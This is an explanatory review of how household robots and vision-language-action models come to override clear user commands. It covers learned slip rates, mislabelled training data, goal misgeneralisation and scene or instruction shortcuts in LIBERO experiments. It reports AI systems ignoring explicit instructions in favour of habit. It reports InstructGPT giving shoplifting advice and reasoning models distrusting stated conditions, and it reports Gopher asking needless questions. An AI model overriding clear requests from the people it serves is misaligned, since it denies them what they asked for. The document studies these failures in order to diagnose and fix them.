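Every label in this example is correct, so this is a generalisation failure. Checking the labels one by one won't find it, so the developer has to compare the proportions in the data with those in real homes.

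### When the robot is too sure of the user's habits

A robot that has learned the correct slip rate of 2% but sets the context prior for green at 0.99 instead of 0.90 will override every "blue" and make the same 100 errors.

A robot could easily arrive at 0.99 by watching this user. Suppose the blue mug is in the dishwasher on nine mornings out of ten, so the user takes the green one, the only clean mug. On the other mornings both are clean, and the user picks blue 10% of the time. The robot will log blue on 1% of all mornings. That count is accurate, but it underestimates how often the user wants blue when they have a choice.

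*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) analyses errors like this, where a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In the extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst possible for their true preferences among the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. A kitchen robot could avoid the dishwasher error by recording which mugs were clean as well as which one the user took.

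The robot's own mistakes can also inflate the prior. Suppose it always brings the green mug and logs each accepted delivery as a choice of green. If the user accepts a fraction *a* of the wrong mugs and corrects the rest, the log will show green in 0.90 + 0.10*a* of requests. When the user accepts more than 80% of the wrong mugs, this figure passes the 0.98 threshold, and the robot has enough logged evidence to keep bringing green every time.

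More generally, inferring what people want requires a model of how they behave, and that model is always somewhat wrong. Horter argues that even mistaken feedback is useful evidence if the system takes common human errors into account, and that discarding it is wasteful. This requires a reasonable account of those errors. In simulated tasks, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that people's irrational behaviour sometimes helped a robot infer their preferences and sometimes hindered it. Wrongly assuming they were noisily rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a much larger one further away. A robot that assumes the person considered both will conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

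How much an error in the model matters depends on what kind of error it is. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a tiny error can lead to an arbitrarily large mistake about someone's preferences, but their proof uses a person whose behaviour is odd in exactly the situations the robot observes. They also proved a more reassuring result:

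E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × D

The left-hand side is the expected squared error in the inferred preferences. D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, and c is a positive constant. If the bound holds, a better model of the person guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The bound requires behaviour to change smoothly with preferences. Roughly, making chocolate more appealing must never make somebody switch from chocolate to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that small modelling errors did little harm in grid games and a lunar-landing game, including with a bias they derived from real players.

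Neither result rules out the mug errors. A learned slip rate of 20% is a large error when the true rate is 2%, and even a small error can change which mug the robot brings if the posterior is close to one half.

### Errors in the language labels of robot datasets

Datasets for training VLAs rarely contain real users' slips. Typically a person steers the robot through a task, and the dataset pairs the recording with an instruction that describes it. That instruction may be wrong, and training can't distinguish an annotator's error from a user's slip, because in both cases the words name one object and the arm picks up another.

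No source here reports how often such mismatches occur naturally, but some datasets clearly have poor labels. *MolmoAct2* (2026) reports that recordings contributed by volunteers often have inaccurate or meaningless instructions, such as "lerobot_test" or "Test run". Its developers used a vision-language model to write new ones, which raised the share of distinct instructions from 22% to 46%. This increase is evidence that the wording became more varied, but it doesn't show that the instructions became more accurate.

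Machine-written labels also need checking. In *ProcVLM* (2026), people reviewed automatically generated descriptions of the steps in 92,465 recordings, and only 49.4% of the recordings passed. The pass rate was 76.6% for Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of datasets from many laboratories, and 33.4% for DROID, another widely used collection. Missing or vague instructions were a common cause of failure in DROID. A recording failed if it had even one wrong description or a step boundary more than a second off, so the failure rate is not the share of commands that named the wrong object.

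Correct labels can also be too narrow. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in several popular datasets were unique. One of these datasets, RT-1, contains more than 3.7 million sentences but only 577 distinct ones, built from 49 words. Those words include "blue" and "green" but not "mug", "no" or "not", so a robot trained on RT-1 alone would never have encountered "no, not the green one". Wanna and colleagues studied only the text and did not check whether the instructions matched the recordings.

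In *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations*, Holk, Takanami and colleagues (2026) tested how mismatches affect a robot by deliberately giving 30% of the recordings in a simulated benchmark the wrong instruction. A robot trained on the corrupted data still succeeded in 86.2% of trials in one set of object-fetching tasks. When the researchers kept the familiar scene but asked for a different object from the usual one, success fell to 15.0%. The robot grasped the usual object in 40.3% of those trials and the requested one in 28.3%.

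The researchers then used an automatic filter to remove suspect recordings. The filter compares each recording with the 30 most similar ones and with the average recording of each task, separately for each camera and for the arm's own sensors. It combines these comparisons into a probability for each task, giving more weight to sensors whose data clearly match one task. It flags the recording if the most probable task differs from its label.

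After filtering, success on the changed commands doubled to 30.9%, and the robot grasped the usual object in only 14.3% of trials. Success on the ordinary tasks fell slightly to 83.2%, so the standard test did not show the improvement. The filter found nearly all the injected errors in this set, which suggests that most of the remaining failures have another cause. The robot may have learned to act on the scene and ignore the words.

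Holk and colleagues also compared removing bad labels with correcting them, again after corrupting 30% of the labels. Real robots had to approach, pick up and place a mug or a sheet of paper. They succeeded in 73.8% of 80 trials with the bad labels left in, 78.8% when the researchers removed the flagged recordings, and 90.0% when they relabelled them. Removing recordings cut success at placing objects from 50% to 40%, probably because it also discarded good examples of the movement. Relabelling raised that success rate to 65%.

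Relabelling helps only if the new labels are right. In a second test with bottles and mugs, the filter's corrections were 97.9% accurate, and success rose from 62.5% to 77.5%. An older method's corrections were 67.2% accurate, and success was 60.0%. With 40 trials for each, the differences in success are uncertain. The filter also needs a fixed list of tasks with several recordings of each, which would be hard to supply for everything a family might ask a robot to do.

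If a user said "blue" by mistake and the robot correctly brought the green mug, the filter would flag the recording and change the instruction to ask for green. A developer who cleaned the data this way would remove nearly all evidence that users misspeak and get a fairly literal robot. In the worked example, that robot makes 20 errors per 1,000 requests instead of 100.

### Remedies and their limits

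A developer can restore realistic proportions without discarding the slips by giving them less weight. In the worked example, counting each mislabelled command about one twelfth as much as a clear one lowers the learned slip rate from 20% to 2%. But it is hard to know that 2% is the right target. If the robot instead used the 8% rate from Nishikawa and colleagues' desktop experiment, it would still bring the blue mug on request to a user who wants green 90% of the time, but never to one who wants green 95% of the time.

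To count slips, the developer must know what people wanted. The most reliable way is to record the intention before the command, for example by having the user tap a picture of a mug and then ask for it aloud. The tap supplies the label, so no annotator has to guess. A simulator can do the same automatically, as in Ramrakhya and colleagues' experiment, where it already stored which cup the user wanted. Real people who have just tapped a picture will probably speak more carefully than usual, so this method may underestimate the slip rate. It is also too much trouble for everyday use, so it only suits paid trials or an occasional sample of requests.

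The third remedy is to collect feedback after the user has seen the alternative. Liang and colleagues trained their other chatbot on ratings based partly on a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. People rated it 3.69 after the conversation and 3.71 once they knew the real outcome, and the regret rate was 23% instead of 64%. A household robot could show the user both mugs before asking for a rating. A user who had accepted the green one out of politeness, or because they thought the blue one was dirty, could then say so.

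A user's choice between two visible mugs shows which one they would like now, which may not be the one they meant when they gave the command. A user might ask for the blue mug and mean it, then see the green one and take that instead. If the developer records the command as a slip, the robot learns to treat a clear command as unreliable. The robot therefore needs to ask both which mug the user meant and which one they would like now.

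## How a habit learned on faulty commands spreads to clear ones

Even if every training label correctly records what the user wanted, the robot can still learn to bring the green mug to someone who clearly asks for the blue one, because more than one rule can fit the same labels.

### Two functions with the same training score

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the problem formally. The developer wants the robot to learn a function that turns an input, such as a camera image and a command, into the right action. Training searches a large family of functions for one with a high score s on the training data. The search can go wrong if the family contains two functions, f₁ and f₂, such that:

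- s(f₁, D_train) and s(f₂, D_train) are both high
- f₁ and f₂ choose different actions in D_test, the situations the robot meets later

Both get the same training score, so which one the robot learns depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting weights.

Shah and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation only if two more conditions hold. The robot must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, which roughly means that a developer could teach it the task there with a little extra tuning. Its behaviour must also amount to doing some other task well. A robot that drops every mug in an unfamiliar kitchen fails the first condition. A robot that brings the green mug to a user who asked for the blue one meets both, as long as it could have fetched the blue one just as easily.

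One of their examples is a travel assistant that learns from a customer's past bookings. Alice hates stopovers, dislikes night flights and prefers cheap tickets. Her true weights for cost, stops and night flying are (−1, −5, −3). In each past choice she took a non-stop flight over one with a stop, but the weights (1, −5, 2) fit those choices just as well. An assistant that learns the second set avoids stopovers but seeks out expensive night flights, even though every booking it learned from correctly reflected what she wanted.

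In practice, it can be hard to tell whether the labels were right. InstructGPT, an early chatbot model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop, although its developers had trained it to be harmless as well as helpful. This looks like goal misgeneralisation, but it would be a specification failure if the people rating its answers had rewarded ones like this. They may have done so, because the developers had told them to put helpfulness first. One of the developers guessed that the raters had disagreed with each other, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

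### Four rules that all bring the green mug

Suppose the training data contain two kinds of command, from users who normally drink from the green mug:

- The user says "Bring me the blue mug" in a house that has only a green one. The user misspoke and wants the green mug.
- The user says "Bring me the green mug" with both mugs on the counter, and means it.

The right answer is always the green mug. Each rule in the table gets every training example right, but each fails on a different clear command.

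| Learned rule | Clear command that exposes it | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the words unless nothing matches them | "Bring me the blue mug", when it is in a closed cupboard | Sees no blue mug and brings the green one without looking further |
| Bring the object that is most likely from context | "Bring me the blue mug", from a user who never uses it | Brings the green mug |
| Do what is usual in this scene | "Bring me the blue mug", from a guest who always uses it | Brings the green mug, because that is what it always takes from this counter |
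| Bring what the user will accept | "Bring me the blue mug", from a user who never complains | Brings the green mug if it is closer |

The first rule does the least harm and is close to how DWIM and SIFToM work. The third already occurs in robot models. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a VLA told to pick up the tomato sauce made its usual movements for the butter.

A developer who wants the robot to catch more slips might add training examples in which both mugs are in view and the user says "blue" but means green. A robot following the first rule would bring the blue mug, which is wrong in these examples, while the other three rules would still score 100%. The added examples therefore eliminate the only one of the four rules that uses the word "blue".

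The data lack examples of people who ask for the blue mug and want it. If some of these people normally drink from the green mug, their requests are evidence against the second and third rules. To provide evidence against the fourth, the data also need people who would have taken the green mug without complaint. Some of these requests will look identical to slips, and the robot will learn whichever answer is more common, so the proportions of the training data matter here too.

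### How many clear commands are enough

If only 1% of the training examples are clear requests for the blue mug, a robot that always brings the green one still scores 99%. Two experiments by Shah and colleagues suggest different answers to how much variety training needs.

The first used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin is normally at the far right, and an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin to the middle, the agent typically ignored it. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident. But when they varied the coin's position during training, even just within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

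In the second game, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always around, and then played for 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. During training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, so the data contained the information it needed. But an agent that overvalued shields did well enough in short episodes. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included time without monsters, fixed the problem.

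The monster game is probably the better guide when household data contain only a few clear requests for the blue mug, because a robot loses very little by ignoring them. The robot's developer could give those requests more weight or collect more of them.

Knowing which kind of variety to add to the training data is harder. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants for Alice and her friends. When the pandemic arrives, it keeps booking restaurants even though it knows she would rather have a video call. The developer never thought to include a pandemic in the training data. A kitchen robot's training data might similarly include no guests or closed cupboards.

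Shah and colleagues also suggest keeping every rule that fits the training data and having the robot ask a person when the rules disagree. For the blue mug on the counter, the first rule chooses blue and the second chooses green, so the robot would ask. But some rule will nearly always disagree with the rest, so a robot that acts only when all the rules agree will ask about a large share of clear commands.

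### Questions with nothing to ask about

A robot can also learn to ask too often, as Shah and colleagues found with Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind announced in 2021. They showed it 10 examples in which a computer evaluates expressions such as "x + y − 3". Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for the value of each one before giving the answer.

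Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given "6 + 2", it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 only after the user replied "6". The instructions at the top of the prompt said that an expression might contain no unknowns and that the computer should give the value once it knew all the variables, but the examples outweighed them. All 10 examples were consistent with asking only when necessary, but also with always asking at least one question first.

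Gopher picked up the pattern from the prompt alone, without retraining. The researchers designed the task to produce this kind of failure, so it doesn't indicate how common such failures are. Gopher is also a very old model now. But a household robot could learn the same habit from examples in which every command is ambiguous and every good response starts with a question. It might then ask "Which mug?" in a kitchen with only one mug.

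### Language models that fall back on convention

More recent evidence comes from tests that give a language model a clear instruction to do something unusual. These tests involve text, not robots, but many robots use a language model to plan their actions.

In *Inverse IFEval*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) looked for conventions in the example answers developers use to train chatbots, then wrote instructions that require breaking those conventions. Such answers usually contain tidy lists, commented code and correct facts. In the test, chatbots must give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs, write code without comments, or answer ten easy questions with exactly five correct answers. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese.

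On the English half, OpenAI's o3 did best with 75.7 out of 100, and the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models without step-by-step reasoning did worst with 30.4. A larger Qwen3 model, also without reasoning, came fifth on IFEval, an older test of ordinary instructions, but only fifteenth on this one. It scored 40.3, while its reasoning version scored 54.2. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

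One of the eight types tests whether the model notices that a question is faulty, which is close to the opposite skill. In one example, two workshops make 36 and 40 televisions a day, and the model must choose their 20-day total from four options between 1,516 and 1,519. The right total is 1,520, so the model should object. The overall score therefore mixes catching a user's mistake with obeying an odd but clear request. The table separates the two, using the English scores for faulty questions and for deliberately wrong answers.

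| Model | Notices a faulty question | Gives wrong answers when told to |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 62.6 | 93.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 29.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9 | 32.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.8 | 0.0 |

A model can be good at both skills, one or neither. A household robot needs both, and a developer who measures only how well it catches slips could end up with the equivalent of GPT-OSS-120B.

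Zhang and colleagues blame the failures on habits from training, which they call "cognitive inertia". That is plausible, but they didn't train matching models with and without the conventional answers, so they haven't shown that the training caused the failures.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, used a cleaner design. They gave models the same question twice, once with a normal instruction and once with an unusual one. The models had to choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or double the answer to an arithmetic problem. The failure rate counts only questions that the model got right under the normal instruction:

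failure rate = P(usual answer under the unusual instruction | right answer under the normal one)

This excludes questions the model couldn't answer in the first place. The table gives results in percent, averaged over three wordings of each instruction, for five sizes of Qwen3.5, measured in billions of parameters. The reading test, RACE-Middle, comes from English exams for schoolchildren.

| Size | Reading, normal accuracy | Reading, failure rate | Sentiment, failure rate | Arithmetic, failure rate |
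|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 96 | 96 | 61 |
| 2 | 81 | 98 | 90 | 22 |
| 4 | 91 | 81 | 29 | 20 |
| 9 | 93 | 25 | 20 | 5 |
| 27 | 95 | 4 | 3 | 18 |

The smallest models could do the reading test but almost never stopped giving the right answer when told to. The largest nearly always complied. The 9-billion model's 25% on reading is harder to interpret, because a model that chose among the four options at random would also hit the right one a quarter of the time. In arithmetic the largest model did worse than the next one down. (The two smallest solved so few of these problems that their failure rates there mean little.)

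Medium-sized models' failure rates depended heavily on wording. On a set of financial news sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's failure rate averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings. A home robot that runs a small model on its own computer, for speed or privacy, could likewise obey one phrasing of a clear command and ignore another.

Farajidizaji and Raina tested one family of models with reasoning switched off, and they say their results show when models fail but not why. A small model may have failed because it had learned to prefer the usual answer, which would be goal misgeneralisation, or because it did not understand the unusual instruction, which would not be.

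In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of a football penalty shoot-out. Fourteen models read short commentaries on 100 matches under each set of rules and named the winners. Their average accuracy was 96.4% under the ordinary rules but 90.7% when a team scored by missing the net. It was 97.1% when a goal earned ice cream instead of a point, so an unusual rule did not in itself lower accuracy. The two reasoning models made no mistakes, while Google's Gemma 2 27B fell from 81% to 48% when misses counted.

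The counting is equally easy under every set of rules, so the obvious explanation for the drop is that the models applied the rules of ordinary football out of habit. But Albright and colleagues concede that the wrong answers may be due to chance, since the models were less confident when they were wrong. A better check would be whether the wrong answers name the team that would have won a normal match. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made the models worse under every set of rules, including the ordinary ones, so that effect has little to do with habit.

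Reasoning helped in two of these studies, but it can also give a model more opportunity to find reasons not to follow an instruction. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the familiar solution no longer worked. Reasoning models often overrode the stated conditions and solved the familiar version. Jang and colleagues call one form of this "input distrust", which resembles a robot deciding that a user who said "blue" can't have meant it.

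### The missing robot experiment

None of these studies trained a model on faulty commands and then measured how it responded to clear ones. A search found no such experiment on a robot, though a wider search might find one.

In a similar case, Röder and Eppe train a simulated robot arm to accept corrections. When the operator names the wrong block, the arm reaches for it, then switches when the operator says "actually, the blue". The arm therefore never has to judge whether the first command is wrong.

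*Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes robots that learn a task partly from a teacher's instructions. They still outperformed a baseline when up to 30% of the instructions were wrong. This result is encouraging, but it measures how well the robots learned the task, not whether they later obeyed a correct instruction that they had reason to doubt.

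Holk and colleagues' experiment with corrupted robot recordings, described in the previous section, did test robots on requests for an unusual object. But the robots were meant to ignore the wrong instructions in the data, rather than learn to correct them.

The missing experiment would need:

- **Known intentions.** Users choose a mug before they speak, so that every label is right.
- **Matched training sets.** Several copies of one robot model learn from the same number of recordings with the same movements, but with different shares of mislabelled commands, such as 0%, 2% and 20%.
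- **Repeated training.** Chance affects which rule a network learns, so one run for each share isn't enough.
- **A check on ability.** Each robot also has to fetch the blue mug for users with no particular habit. If it can't, the failure is one of skill.

The researchers would then compare how often each copy obeys clear requests for the blue mug from users with different habits.

How strong a user's habit must be before the robot overrides a clear command helps to identify what the robot learned. A robot that correctly weighs words against habits, but learned a slip rate of 20% from its data, should override "blue" only for users who choose green more than 80% of the time. If it also overrides a user who chooses green 60% of the time, it has learned something broader, such as ignoring the colour altogether. The developer could address the first problem by giving the slips less weight in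 training, but the second probably requires training on many more clear requests for the blue mug.

Simulation would be the cheapest place to start. Researchers could take an existing set of simulated recordings, change the colour named in some commands, and add a record of each user's habits.

### A goal or just a shortcut

The word "goal" may seem odd for a robot that brings the green mug. The robot may have learned only a shortcut that links a certain counter to a certain movement, and may not want anything.

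Shah and colleagues accept this possibility. Their definition requires only that the robot's behaviour amounts to performing some task well, not that the robot represents a goal internally or desires anything. They even apply it to image classifiers, such as one that learned to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. By this standard, many shortcuts are cases of goal misgeneralisation, and the objection is mostly about terminology.

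The word still matters if it leads a developer to expect the wrong behaviour. A developer can test what the robot has learned by moving the green mug to another room and asking for the blue one. If the robot has learned to fetch the green mug, it will go and look for it, but if it has learned a movement, it will reach for the place where the green mug used to be. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a VLA repeated a movement in this way, closing its gripper on empty air after researchers had removed a bottle of salad dressing. This is better described as an ordinary generalisation failure, because the VLA wasn't competently pursuing anything. It is also easier to notice than the failure of a robot that searches the house and comes back with the wrong mug.

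Another objection is that the known examples of goal misgeneralisation come mostly from very simple systems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of these failures is nearly severe enough to make an AI system catastrophically dangerous, and that current language models understand perfectly well why the goals in these examples are mistaken. The paper reports that GPT-4o, when told to suppose that its goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, pointed out competing aims such as saving lives and preventing suffering.

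That argument is about catastrophes, and the same paper accepts that some goal misgeneralisation may arise and escape detection. Even a small amount is enough to make a robot bring someone the wrong mug. A model may also be able to explain the right behaviour without doing it. Farajidizaji and Raina's small models could answer the questions but still didn't follow the instruction. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports a similar gap in models that handle both images and text, although these models obeyed too readily. Many could identify a missing object or a contradiction when asked directly. Otherwise, they often identified the problem in their reasoning but followed the user's wording anyway.

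## Robot policies that let the scene override a clear command

The robot models in this section learned by imitating recordings of a robot at work. None of them learned to infer what users mean, and their training included no misspoken commands to correct or user habits to consider. Yet in a familiar scene, they often do the usual task even when someone clearly asks for a different one.

A *scene shortcut* is a learned rule that picks the action from the look of the scene and ignores the command. It is one of the candidate rules that fit the green-mug examples: "do what is usual in this scene". These models show that a robot can learn to disregard clear commands even when nearly every command it trained on was clear. They provide no evidence that training on faulty commands reduces obedience to clear ones.

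### Training scenes that give the answer away

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks that researchers use to train and compare VLAs. It has four suites of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* points out that the standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects shifted by barely visible amounts, and that leading models score above 90% on it.

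The same paper replaced the command "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "xxx" and "fdsgfdsgsd". The VLA made almost the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing. When the original command was kept but alphabet soup was put where the dressing had been, the VLA grasped the soup.

These observations cover a single task, with no count of how often the behaviour occurred. A meaningless string also contains no instruction, so carrying on with the usual task might be a sensible guess. The test is evidence that the robot can do the task without a meaningful command, but not that it would disobey a real one.

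*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a vision-language-action (VLA) model gains from commands by training one that was never given any. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it, this model succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with commands.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, training on all four suites together. The table gives success rates in percent.

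| Suite | Trained with commands | Trained without commands |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, so a robot can pick the right task by recognising the scene. In Goal, all the tasks share the same objects, and the bowl might have to go in the drawer or on the stove. The model without commands scored about what a robot would get by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. The 97.4% score shows that this kind of model can learn to use words when the scene leaves a choice.

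Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead tested models that had been trained with commands, removing the command only at test time. OpenVLA-OFT's average on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. The average for π0.5, a widely used VLA from Physical Intelligence, fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and the average for π0, an earlier model in the same family, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%. So the models rely on the scene to very different degrees, although their standard scores are nearly the same.

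### Why redundant words lose their effect

Lian and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule, applied to movements instead of intentions. If v is what the camera sees, ℓ the command and a the robot's movement, then:

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The first factor, p(a | v), is the *vision-only prior*, which describes what the robot usually does in a scene like this. It has the same role as the context prior in the mug calculation. The fraction after it measures how much the command should change that prior. If the scene already determines the command, the top and bottom of the fraction are both close to 1, so the product is close to the vision-only prior.

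The same point can be put as a limit on information:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left-hand side measures how much the command and the movement reveal about each other once the scene is known. The right-hand side, the *entropy*, measures how uncertain the command is to somebody who can see only the scene. Suppose a developer has many recordings of a counter with a blue mug and a green one. If half of the commands are for the blue mug and half are for the green one, the entropy is 1 bit. If one in 100 is for the blue mug, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and if none are, it is zero.

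Unlike the overrides in the mug calculation, this failure doesn't depend on slips. The robot may still bring the green mug even if every recording matches its command. Nothing in the data teaches it to distrust the word, but training never penalises it for ignoring the word, so this is a generalisation failure.

The limit also doesn't prove that the robot will ignore an unusual command, because the limit applies only to the training data, where such commands are rare or absent.

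### Counterfactual commands in familiar scenes

A *counterfactual command* is a feasible command to do something other than what is usually done in a familiar scene. Fang and colleagues wrote 50 of them for LIBERO's scenes and called the set LIBERO-CF. Some target an object that had only been part of the background, some require a longer sequence with a new target, and 15 target objects that were absent from the robots' LIBERO training.

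The researchers tested three models already trained on standard LIBERO. In each trial, they recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object and whether the robot completed the requested task. They also recorded the same two results for the task the robot had learned in that scene. The table gives averages in percent.

| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Touched usual object | Completed usual task |
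|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

The most informative result is in the last column, where π0.5 completed the usual task more than four times as often as the one in the command. A clumsy robot would fail at both tasks. In a kitchen, a robot with this fault might be told "Bring me the blue mug" and competently deliver the green one.

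Some of the failures come from a lack of skill. In one suite, Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from the scene and repeated the same commands. On average, the three models touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and completed the task in 40.0%, up from 20.0%. The usual object had evidently been drawing the arm away. Even without it, the robots still failed 60% of the time, so a low success rate on unusual commands can reflect a lack of skill as well as disobedience.

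The researchers found the same tendency in a real robot arm running π0.5. They gave it 20 recordings of one task in each scene and a single recording of each of two alternatives. One scene contained three identical white cups, and the usual task was to pick up the middle one. The robot touched the left cup in 20% of the trials that called for it, and the right cup in 30%. These rates are rough because there were only 10 trials per command, but the movements for the three cups are so similar that a lack of skill can hardly explain the failures.

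### A word that triggers a movement

A robot can respond to every command without understanding it. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot had to grasp one of two objects. The command identified the object either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The robots had seen all the objects and locations in training, but the test combined commands and layouts in new ways. For example, the word "red" had gone with a downward movement in training, but in the test the red object was at the top.

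The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model grasped the right object. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T-N1.6, a model from Nvidia, was wrong 95% of the time when the command named a colour. A robot that ignored the colour would have done much better. The model had apparently linked "red" to moving down, and it moved down whether or not the red object was there.

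Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object whatever the command, which was correct for "top" and "red". Anyone who tested only "red" would see a score of 95% and take it for good colour recognition. The scores for π0.5 are harder to interpret. It often stopped before reaching either object, and the paper suggests that the learned downward movement and the sight of the target above cancelled each other out. But all the scores are multiples of 5, so each could come from as few as 20 trials. With that few, none of π0.5's results would differ clearly from guessing.

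In the same study, robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When told to pack fries and then a drink, they tended to reach for the burger first. Success rates were 40% to 75% on the two familiar sequences, but on the new one they fell to 15% for GR00T-N1.6, 5% for π0.5 and zero for Being-H0.5. A household robot that had learned to start breakfast with the green mug might reach for it even when the user asks only for toast and juice.

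The study attributes this partly to the way developers shrink vision-language models to run quickly on robots. When a small model received one low-resolution image instead of several detailed ones, it lost most of its ability to locate objects from descriptions, and its score on one test fell from 29.5 to 7.5. Poor vision would make a robot more likely to rely on memorised movements. But poor vision can't be the whole explanation, because GR00T-N1.6 picked the wrong object too consistently for a robot that just couldn't see the colours.

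### A name that triggers a place

The newest of these studies, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, corrects the impression that all VLAs simply follow the scene. The researchers tested six models on LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test they kept the scene the same but asked for a different object, and chose cases in which three possible destinations were separate:

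- the place where the robot usually reaches in this scene
- the place where the requested object stood in the training recordings
- the place where the requested object is now

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the first of these, as expected from a scene shortcut. Changing the command made almost no difference to them. The three π models (π0, π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5) responded to the new name but went to the object's old place. Zhang and colleagues call this an *instruction shortcut*.

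Suppose that in training the blue mug always stood to the left of the sink and the green mug to the right, but somebody has since swapped them. If the user asks for the blue mug, a robot with an instruction shortcut links "blue" to the left side, reaches there and picks up the green mug. The user may think the robot has overridden the command, although it did respond to the word "blue".

These results seem to conflict with LIBERO-CF, where π0 and π0.5 mostly went for the scene's usual object. This may be because many LIBERO-CF commands name objects that the robots never had to fetch in training. If a robot hasn't learned to link a name to a place, the name can't guide its arm, so the arm's movement depends on the scene instead. Neither study tested this explanation.

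Zhang and colleagues then asked whether π0.5 fails because it can't find an object that has moved. They examined its *attention*, the weights that determine how much one part of a network's input draws on another. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention from the bottle's name to the bottle's new position rose from zero to 30%. In π0, attention from the name did not shift to the new position. So π0.5 seems to locate the object but still reach for the wrong place.

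To find out why, the researchers blocked two routes by which the command can affect the arm. In the first, the object's name passes to the parts of the network that process the image, and from there to the parts that produce movements. In the second, the command passes directly to the parts that produce movements. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials, not counting cases that another shortcut could explain. Blocking the image route reduced this number to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

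When somebody moves the object, the two routes therefore send the arm to different places, and the arm usually follows the direct route. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. A standard test can't reveal this conflict because it leaves the object where both routes lead.

### Commands about how to move

The experiments described so far changed which object or task the robot should choose. People also give instructions about how to do a task, such as "pick it up by the handle" or "a bit further left". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls these "How-level" instructions and tests five VLAs on them in SIMPLER, a simulator with a small robot arm. Two of the five, including LangForce, have features meant to make them follow commands better.

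The researchers collected failed trials and had a vision-language model write a correction for each, explaining what to do differently. Of 50 corrections checked, 44 matched what had gone wrong. The researchers then reran each trial from the same starting position in three ways: with the correction added to the command, with an inverted correction that gave the opposite advice, and with no correction but a new random seed. The table gives the percentage of failed trials that succeeded when rerun.

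| Models | Failed trials | New seed only | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two VLAs meant to follow commands better | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

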